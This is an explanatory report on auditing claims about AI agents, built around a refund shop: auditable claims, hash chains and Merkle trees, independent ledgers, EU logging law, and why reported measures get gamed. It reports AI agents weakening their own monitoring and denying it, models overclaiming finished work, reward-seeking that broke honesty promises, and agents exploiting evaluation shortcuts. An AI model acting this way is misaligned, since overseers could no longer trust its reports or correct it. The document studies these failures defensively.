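Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict. They adapt the idea from professional auditing, where an auditor asks before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable. For the shop, the four might look like this:

| Element | What the shop's statement leaves open | An auditable version |
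|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Does a $240 refund in three payments of $80 need approval? | Refund policy, version 4: if payments on an order total more than $100, a manager must first approve the order number and the amount |
| Actions and period | Which refunds, and when? | Every payment that the agents made from 1 to 31 August |
| Records and their writers | Where would an exception show up? | The payment ledger (written by the payment provider), the approval log (the approval system) and the run logs (the harness) |
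| Decision rule | How many exceptions make the claim false? | One is enough |

If the shop settled these points only after seeing the records, it could decide that "refund" had always meant a single payment, and the three payments of $80 would no longer count. A claim such as "our agents are safe" specifies none of the four points, so no amount of logging could show whether it is true.

For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts:

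- **Supported**: the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action met the policy.
- **Contradicted**: the records establish that at least one action in scope broke the policy.
- **Undecidable**: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

### One email without a grant

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its policy requires a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorization server, for each external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out.

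The auditable claim is that every such email the agent sent in March met version 3 of this policy. Three records bear on it: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The researchers show what an auditor could conclude from five different states of the evidence:

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't record any emails |
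| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and the attachment, and the server logged the approval first | This email met the policy |
| C | For another email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| D | For a third email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
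| E | The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

In state C, somebody apparently clicked "yes" in the chat window. The agent's own software recorded the click, which did not grant the agent authorization. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft internet standard for agent authorization under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The shop would have the same problem if an agent asked "OK to go ahead?" and logged the manager's reply. Unless a separate system records the order number and the amount, nobody can tell whether the manager approved $120 or $1,200.

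A valid grant would still not show what the approver understood. The shop's planted errors provide better evidence of that, and the managers caught 9 in 20 of them.

No grant turns up in state C or state D. In state C, the server's log is complete, so no grant existed. In state D, a grant may have been in the part of the log that the firm lost. Zhao and colleagues would report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping but not as a breach of the approval policy.

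### Why one exception is enough

State C contradicts the claim about March even if the firm has lost every other record for the month. The gateway shows that the email went out, and the complete log of grants shows that nobody approved it.

Support is harder to establish. Suppose the shop has only the harness's logs, which show 900 refunds above $100 in August, all approved. Two different months could have produced those logs:

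1. The agents paid 900 such refunds, and managers approved all of them.
2. The agents paid 901, nobody approved the last one, and the harness didn't log it.

The logs are identical, so any fixed rule for reading them must give the same verdict for both months. A reliable rule must return "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that no reliable rule can return "supported" if an unrecorded violation could have happened without changing the independent records. In the shop, the payment ledger removes the ambiguity because it includes the 901st payment.

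The proofs assume that independent records are accurate, and that the operator's own log may omit actions but contains no false entries. The second assumption is questionable, because software can write false entries. In state C, the agent's log is also the evidence that the agent sent the email, rather than a person using its account. For the shared account in state E, Zhao and colleagues propose having the gateway record which program sent each email, which would help in state C too. They haven't tested the method on real records.

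A claim about "every" refund is also hard to meet, because one exception makes it false, just as a thousand would. With 46,000 payments a month, the shop will probably find an exception eventually. It could instead claim that managers approved at least 99 percent of refunds above $100, and test this with a random sample. It would have to draw the sample from the payment ledger, because a sample from the harness's logs could never include a payment that the harness failed to log.

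### "I ran the tests" and "all tests pass"

Agents' reports mix claims about what the agent did with claims about what resulted. A reader checks a claimed action against the tool call that carried it out, and a claimed outcome against the later step that measured it.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests" | Action | The command that started them | A plan to run them |
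| "All tests pass" | Outcome | The result of a full test run after the last change to the code | A pass from before that change |
| "I called the payment system" | Action | The call in the log, with the order number and the amount | A ticket marked "resolved" |
| "The customer has her $64" | Outcome | A completed payment to her in the payment ledger | The call, which may have failed |

Checking a claim about an outcome requires knowing when the evidence was produced. If an agent runs the tests, sees them pass and then edits another file, the log contains a real pass that no longer supports the claim that the code passes the tests.

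The two kinds of evidence can't replace each other. Liu, Guo and colleagues write in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent system can return a correct and harmless answer after using resources it had no permission to use. Similarly, a refund agent can pay the right person without checking her identity.

Even test output can be false by the time it reaches the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a small program between a coding agent and its tools. When a test failed, the program changed the output to a pass before the model or the log received it. The model had only the false output to go on, so its report that the tests passed was wrong but matched the log.

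The researchers detected the falsified results because they had separately recorded the exit code of each test process. An exit code is a number that a program returns when it finishes, and by convention 0 means success. In all 11 runs where the program had changed a failure into a pass, the exit code contradicted the log. The same check raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

An exit code of 0 shows that the tests ran without a failure, but not that they were good. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers missed silent defects in code that had passed its checks.

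### How a tamper-evident log works

The harness's logs and the independent records are useful only if nobody has altered them. Engineers call this property integrity, and they protect it with a tamper-evident log, which makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them.

It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint is 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

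In a **hash chain**, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose a refund agent pays $640 instead of $64. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check: match | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid $640 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Confirmation email: time-out | a94b | 3d07 |

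Someone who wants to hide the mistake changes the second entry to "Paid $64". An auditor then recalculates the fingerprints from the text:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check: match | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Paid $64 | 7c1e | **e52f** |
| 3 | Confirmation email: time-out | **a94b** | 3d07 |

The third entry still contains a94b, but the second now produces e52f, so the auditor knows that somebody changed the log.

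A more careful forger would also rewrite the third entry to contain e52f. This changes the entry's fingerprint to, say, 91cc and makes the chain consistent again. Only someone who knows that the last fingerprint used to be 3d07 can now detect the forgery. Operators therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to another party, such as an auditor, who keeps it as a **checkpoint**. Because each fingerprint depends on all the earlier entries, one checkpoint is enough to reveal a change to any of them.

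A **signature** is a value computed from the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. A forger without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, but the operator, or an intruder who has taken over the machine that holds the key, can still sign a rewritten log.

A **Merkle tree** lets the auditor check one entry without reading the rest. With four entries, the software hashes the fingerprints of entries 1 and 2 together, does the same for entries 3 and 4, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the shop supplies the fingerprint of entry 1 and the combined fingerprint of entries 3 and 4. The auditor uses these and entry 2 to recompute the root, then checks whether it matches the root on her checkpoint.

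Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log of n entries needs about log₂ n fingerprints. If the shop's 50,000 runs produce five entries each, the proof for one entry takes 18 fingerprints, or 576 bytes. The shop could use such proofs to prove to a customer what her refund log contained without showing her anyone else's.

### What tamper evidence costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) traces hash-chained audit logs to a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. It also repeats their warning that nobody can trust entries written after an intruder takes control of the machine. For tree-based logs, *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) credits Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, who showed in 2009 that a proof for a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes.

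Both 2026 papers apply these methods to agents. Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain and a Merkle tree, and publishes a checkpoint on a public blockchain after every 100 events. Recording an event typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. For the shop's 250,000 events a month, the difference adds up to seven seconds of computing and 60 megabytes of storage. Preparing each checkpoint takes about 30 milliseconds. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assume for a low-cost blockchain, the shop's checkpoints would cost less than $6 a month.

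To test the protection, they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry contains its fingerprint. The Merkle tree detected those too. If the operator showed different people different versions of the log, only the published checkpoints exposed it.

Zhang's system, PunkGo, keeps a Merkle tree on the user's own computer. The typical delay was at most 1.3 milliseconds per action, and the proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 took 448 bytes. When Zhang changed the third of five events directly in storage, the event's fingerprint no longer matched. Someone with full control of the computer could still rewrite the storage and rebuild the tree, so PunkGo too would need checkpoints stored elsewhere.

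These delays are tiny compared with the seconds an agent spends waiting for its model to respond. The systems' own developers made the measurements, and those for the first system used mostly simulated events, but the shop could tolerate delays a hundred times longer than measured.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Tamper evidence reveals changes to the entries in a log, but it can't show whether the log contains everything that happened, a separate property called completeness. If the harness never records the $640 payment, the entry for the email contains the fingerprint of the identity check, and the chain is still valid. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because they cover the same incomplete log.

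Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim for completeness. Zhang claims completeness only for actions that agents submit to PunkGo and that pass its checks. PunkGo records the result and exit code that the agent submits rather than running commands itself, so a false exit code would go into the log with a valid proof. By default it also leaves out the actions it refuses, so an overseer couldn't use its log to count near misses.

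Dai and colleagues tested how much a valid hash chain proves about a log. They added a chain to the log of aider, a widely available coding harness, and made aider falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it exposed none of the omissions or fabrications.

They caught all 28 with a second record, which they call a ledger. A program outside the harness recorded every message between the harness and the model, every process that started, and every file that changed. The researchers then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission, and anything found only in the log was a fabrication. In one run, the log ended with a report that the tests passed, but the ledger showed that the model had stopped before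 writing that report.

The experiment matters more because harnesses sometimes leave things out by themselves. SWE-agent, a popular research harness, did so in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. It accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three at once, SWE-agent rejected them and requested a single call, but logged neither the model's reply nor the rejection. The log still looked complete. Dai and colleagues also inspected the code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

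Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered logs either. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 logs and asked readers whether each log they saw, altered or original, had been changed. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37 and 10 percent, respectively.

Comparing the records worked much better. In the strictest test, for which the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs, it exposed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it exposed 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves. An operator should expect to do some of this tuning for its own harness.

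The tests covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and they relied on the operator to keep the ledger honestly. For one set of runs, the researchers checked the ledger against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched exactly.

### Comparing the shop's records

The refund shop already has most of what it needs, because other systems keep records of the actions that matter most:

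| Action | Independent record | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a customer | Payment ledger | The payment provider |
| Send a confirmation | Delivery log | The mail gateway |
| Get a manager's approval | Approval log | The approval system |
| Check a customer's identity | Log of completed checks | The identity service |
| Issue store credit | None | |

The shop has to match these records with the harness's logs entry by entry, in both directions, because totals can hide errors. If the ledger and the logs both show 46,000 payments in August, 12 payments in the ledger could still be missing from the logs, and 12 payments in the logs could never have been made. Software can do the matching every night if both records include the same case number for each payment.

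Store credit is the weak point in this table. If an agent issues $500 of credit and the harness fails to log it, no other record will show it. The shop could make the agents issue credit through a separate service that keeps its own log, or stop letting them issue credit. More generally, an independent record covers only actions that pass through the system that writes it. An agent with a second way to send money could avoid the payment ledger.

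### Who controls the log and the alerts

Records can't provide an independent check on an agent's claims if the agent can change them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of the system that monitors them, and that one had wrongly denied doing so (Reuters, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

An agent should therefore control neither its own log nor the list of people who receive alerts about it. Even with a complete log and an accurate monitor, an agent could stop alerts from reaching anyone by removing the on-call engineer's number or muting the alert channel.

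For the refund agents, this is mostly a matter of permissions. They need access to orders, payments and email, but not to the storage that holds their logs or to the alert system's settings. In their strictest test, Dai and colleagues gave the ledger its own database accounts and blocked every network connection except those through the program that kept the ledger. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The shop could also send itself a test alert every day, so that somebody notices if the alerts stop.

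The rule is harder to apply to coding agents because the software they edit may include the monitors. An operator can still require a person to approve any change to monitoring code, and can run the live monitors from a copy that the agents can't access.

The staff who run the agents may have reasons to alter a log, so another party should hold the checkpoints. That party may not be independent of the operator, which is a separate problem.

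### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act will require logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. Three articles divide up the work:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
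| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system in its work | Keep the logs for a period that suits the system's use, and for at least six months |

Other laws, particularly those on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. All three duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the same dates as the Act's incident-reporting rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties to these dates, generally exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

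The EU AI Act's *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

For every other high-risk system, Article 12 doesn't list what the logs must contain, and it doesn't require tamper evidence or an independent record. As Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, so a firm could meet its logging duty and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

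The refund agents are unlikely to count as high-risk, so the shop can choose how long to keep its logs. Six months may be too short. One case that OpenAI published in September 2026 was already eleven months old, and an operator that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of it left to show an outsider who asked.

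## Why are reported measures gamed, and what reduces it?

Good records help an auditor catch a false claim, but they don't remove the incentive to make one. That incentive grows when people use a report to decide who earns a bonus, which supplier keeps its contract, or how a developer trains its next model. Gaming means raising a reported measure without improving what it is supposed to measure. A refund agent that marks a ticket "resolved" without issuing the refund is gaming the completion rate, whether or not it intends to.

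### Two laws and a model of effort

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later reworded this into the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. One of his examples was a crackdown on crime in which police left some crimes unrecorded and classified others as less serious.

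*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why this happens, which neither law does: most jobs have several parts, an employer can measure only some of them, and rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest.

Suppose the shop pays its human reviewers a bonus for closing tickets, which it can count, but nothing extra for checking them carefully, which it can't. In a simplified version of the model, a reviewer puts effort a into closing tickets and effort b into checking them. She values each unit of either at m, because she wants to do the job well, and earns a bonus of w for each unit of a. Her fatigue is ½(a² + b²) + kab, where k is between 0 and 1 and measures how much harder one part becomes when she is also working on the other. Her best choice is then

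a = m/(1 + k) + w/(1 − k²)

b = m/(1 + k) − kw/(1 − k²).

The bonus raises a and lowers b. In the table, m is 6 and k is 0.5. The work is worth a × b to the shop because a closed ticket that nobody checked is worth nothing.

| Bonus (w) | Effort on closing (a) | Effort on checking (b) | Value to the shop (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

In this table, a small bonus helps and a large one does harm. But the count of closed tickets keeps rising as the bonus grows, so a manager who saw only that count would keep raising the bonus.

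Holmström and Milgrom show that the best bonus is zero in the extreme case where the worker doesn't mind which part of the job she does and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part. They also suggest giving the measurable work to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measurable work doesn't pull effort away from the rest.

### Eight minutes and an eye hospital

Gaming occurred on a large scale among English hospitals and ambulance services in the early 2000s. The government gave them star ratings based on a few targets, and managers of badly rated organisations could lose their jobs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood describe the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

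One target was for ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings, some services reached about 40 percent in that time. By 2003, even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

Some of that improvement was real, but inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

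The Bristol Eye Hospital case fits the multitask model more closely. The hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight as a result. Every figure for new patients could have been accurate, so an audit of those figures would have found nothing wrong.

Waiting times did fall, so Bevan and Hood don't conclude that targets are useless. They object that nobody could say how much of the improvement was genuine, since the government had no systematic way to check the numbers.

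Falsified results often cluster just within a limit. If the refund agents split payments to avoid needing a manager's approval, a chart of payment amounts will show a spike just under $100. The overseer should compare it with a chart of order prices, because shops often charge $99 and refunds of those orders would also cause a spike there.

### How training can teach an agent to overclaim

A refund agent earns no bonus, but its developer probably trained it with rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another AI model. The invented scores below show what can happen when it reads only the agent's report:

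| What happened | What the agent reports | Score if the grader reads only the report | Score if the grader also checks the mail gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email went out | "Confirmation sent" | 10 | 10 |
| The email failed | "Confirmation failed" | 6 | 6 |
| The email failed | "Confirmation sent" | 10 | 0 |

The first grader scores a false claim that an email was sent above an honest report that it failed, so training favours the false claim. This can happen without anyone intending it, including the model. As Yang and colleagues put it, an evaluator rewards the report rather than the work when it credits stated success without examining the records.

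Two training projects show models learning to do this. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a judge scored a model's answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer must contain. As training went on, the model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still score those answers highly. The researchers then regraded such answers with a stricter judge, which had to quote the text that met each requirement. They removed the credit if the quotation was only a heading.

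The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) simulates software for agents to practise on by predicting what a tool would return after each action. During training it began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. This is weaker evidence about overclaiming, because the simulator wasn't reporting on its own work. Yang and colleagues cite a third case, SALMON, in which an assistant learned to add that its answers were helpful or perfect.

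In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined whether training makes a model more responsive to what it believes a grader wants. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run with no safety training, and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while in the other the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

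| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two copies of each version differed only in these documents, so the experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the difference in behaviour. It is also good evidence that the effect grew during this training run. The effect also grew on some other coding and alignment tasks, though by varying amounts. But breaking a promise isn't the same as misreporting finished work, and OpenAI did not release these intermediate versions publicly.

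In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research connects training to the overclaiming that users see. He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking". In his work with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and then reported that they had finished. They especially skipped parts that software couldn't easily check, as a worker would in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

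Greenblatt expects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training, but he didn't test this. He also says he gives models unusually difficult work and leaves them alone for long periods. Both models now have successors, and he thought it about 70 percent likely that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

Researchers have shown that a judge can reward empty claims, that a model trained with such a judge can learn to make them, and that one model became more sensitive to its grader during training. These findings could plausibly explain why today's commercial agents overclaim so often, but this has not been shown. A model could also overclaim because the reports it learned from nearly always describe finished work.

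When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. The question is useful whatever the cause, and the shop could easily add it to the end of every run. The answer would be another self-report, though, and would need checking like any other.

### The best of twenty

Operators and developers can mislead readers using only true numbers. Suppose a supplier wants to sell the shop a refund agent that is right 88 percent of the time. It tests the agent on 20 batches of 100 refunds and advertises the best batch. By chance alone, batch results vary with a standard deviation of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or 3.2 points. The best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate, so the advertised rate will be about 94 percent.

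Agents do this too, as in the benchmark where they submitted the best of many near-identical experiments. Alfaqeeh and colleagues identify that benchmark as InnovationEval, which Owen (2026) published for the research institute Epoch AI. Little of the claimed improvement remained when the evaluation removed selection beyond what the task's rules allowed.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts can favor those that cheated, because cheating can inflate the score. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions by AI research agents, each the best of three attempts at a task. Sixteen of them (6.3 percent) exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, more than five times the number that contained a new idea. Because these solutions were selected for their scores, the share of all attempts that exploited shortcuts may well have been lower.

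The shop can protect itself by asking how many versions and batches the supplier tried, and by running the chosen agent once on refunds the supplier has never seen. If the 94 percent was luck, the new result will probably be close to 88.

Omissions from a developer's own safety reports are harder to detect. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well behaved than he expected from Anthropic's system cards. He attributes some of the gap to his unusual use of the models and some to Anthropic relying too heavily on its own metrics and internal experience. He suggests that the rest may come from commercial incentives to understate problems, though he doesn't claim to know. Outsiders can't tell how much each explanation contributes without seeing the tests that Anthropic ran and didn't publish.

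The shop's own managers face the same temptation. The head of customer service is responsible for the monthly report. If her bonus depends on the completion rate, she has a reason to leave handovers out of the denominator, which would raise the rate from 96 to 99 percent.

### Measures that nobody trains on

Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests keeping some measures out of bonuses, and the same reasoning applies to training. If the supplier trains its next refund agent on the verdicts of the shop's monitor, the monitor will probably flag fewer reports. But the overseer won't know whether the agent has become more accurate or has learned which wording the monitor accepts. She needs a second measure that the supplier never uses in training, such as the monthly comparison of 400 claims with the payment ledger.

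This protection is only partial. If the supplier tries ten versions of the agent and sells the one that does best on the ledger comparison, the measure has influenced which version is sold, even though nobody trained on it. Greenblatt makes a similar point about developers, who choose between training methods based on how the resulting models behave in use and on tests.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user's preference and the grader's as a test, and sided with the user. They chose the example by hand, so it shows only that this can happen. A good result on a measure kept out of training is more reassuring when the test looks like ordinary work.

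### Measures in pairs

An overseer can also pair each measure with another that would get worse if someone gamed the first. At the Bristol Eye Hospital, the government could have paired the waiting time for new patients with the delay to follow-up appointments. At the refund shop, the overseer can pair "tickets resolved" with the share of customers who write again about the same order within two weeks, because an agent that closes tickets without paying refunds will raise both.

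*Qwen-AgentWorld* similarly took nine tenths of the training reward from the judge and one tenth from a fixed rule that marked a prediction right or wrong, so self-praise couldn't affect that tenth. The judge also scored predictable content by exact match, so self-praise there earned nothing.

Paired measures still leave other parts of the job unmeasured. An agent could pay promptly, send every confirmation and still be rude to customers. Adding a measure for each omission could make the report longer than anyone has time to read. It is better to change the partner measure occasionally and to keep reading some logs without any particular measure in mind.

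### Credit for an honest gap

If an agent got the same score for honestly reporting that it had failed to send an email as for sending it, it would have no incentive to falsely claim success, but also none to send the email.

Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for reporting success, 0 if a check shows the report is false, and r for admitting failure. If the developer checks 5 percent of reports, a false claim of success earns 0.95 on average, so admitting failure earns more only if r is above 0.95. An agent that gives up immediately and says so would then earn almost as much as one that finishes the job. If the developer checks half of the reports, a false claim earns only 0.5 on average. An r of 0.6 would then be enough to favour honesty, and finishing the job would still earn 0.4 points more than admitting failure.

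Credit for honesty therefore works best alongside frequent checks. These are easier for developers to do in training, where software may be able to check every attempt, than for the shop to do with live refunds.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained models to judge whether computer programs were correct or had bugs, and varied how much an honest verdict of "buggy" earned relative to a bluff. According to the paper's calculations, if the honest verdict's expected reward were more than about 2.2 times the bluff's on these tasks, training would also push the models to call correct programs buggy.

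At a ratio of 2, the two models recognised correct programs about as often after 100 training steps as before (79 and 78 percent, compared with 80 and 74), although one dropped to 65 percent during training. The ceiling will differ for other tasks. In the refund shop, an agent trained with too much credit for admissions might report failures that hadn't happened, and staff would then refund some customers twice.

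### The price of a false report

Random checks are the remedy with the clearest arithmetic. Suppose the supplier gains $10,000 from each false report that nobody detects, and the shop checks a random 5 percent of reports. Let G be the gain, q the chance that a check exposes a false report, and F the penalty. On average, a false report earns

(1 − q)G − qF.

This is negative, so that lying doesn't pay, only if

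F > G(1 − q)/q = $10,000 × 0.95/0.05 = $190,000.

The penalty has to be 19 times the gain because the supplier gets away with 19 false reports for every one that the shop catches. More frequent checks reduce it quickly:

| Chance that a check exposes a false report | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $390,000 |
| 5% | $190,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 |

The first row applies if the shop checks 5 percent of reports and its checkers recognise only half of the false ones they check. Half isn't a pessimistic assumption, given how often people miss an agent's errors.

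If the shop checks almost nothing and relies on the threat of an enormous penalty, it may be unable to collect. A small supplier can go bankrupt instead of paying, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce contract penalties that are out of proportion to the harm. The shop will do better to check more reports and to concentrate on those where the supplier would gain most from lying, such as the one that decides whether its contract continues. The threat of losing that contract can also serve as much of the penalty.

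This calculation works for firms, which have money to lose, compare costs with gains and expect to be in business next year. A model has no money to lose. If the shop catches an agent in a false report, the same model will handle refunds the next day with the same tendencies unless somebody retrains or replaces it.

The arithmetic affects a model only through training, where a low score after a check replaces the fine. The model may still learn something narrower than its developer intended, such as to report failures only in situations that resemble the checked ones. Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that training against bad behaviour of any kind may change only what a model believes will earn a reward in particular settings. The shop should therefore penalise the supplier, which can change the model, and test each new version to see whether the model's behaviour has changed.

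### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Auditors have incentives too, and these can make their checks unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this in a randomised experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an environmental audit every year (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

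Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules were strict on paper. The regulator certified auditors and recertified them every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

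The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
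- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. Under the new one, auditors were 80 percent less likely to file such a reading, a drop of 23 percentage points. The result held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the drop didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

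Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Accurate reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. With backchecks alone, for example, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win its next client.

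### Who audits the AI developers?

The Gujarat experiment suggests four questions to ask about any outside audit: who chooses the auditor, who pays, who repeats some of the work, and what happens to the auditor if the findings are wrong. Few of these questions have good answers under current arrangements for AI developers.

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published outside investigations of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR read roughly 1,300 transcripts, far more than outsiders usually see. But the agents were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so the investigators depended on OpenAI for the evidence. A second team would need the same access to repeat the work, whereas the engineers in Gujarat could repeat theirs by returning to the same chimney. OpenAI also had to approve the text of METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

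Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, could see more and see it sooner. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These commitments are voluntary, so each company can still influence who comes in and what they see. Working closely with a company may also bias evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

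The same four questions apply to state measures such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry. Gujarat already had a legal duty to audit and a list of certified auditors when 29 percent of readings were falsely reported as within the limit. A duty creates demand for audits and a registry can keep out unqualified people, but neither is enough if the company still picks and pays the auditor and nobody repeats the auditor's work.

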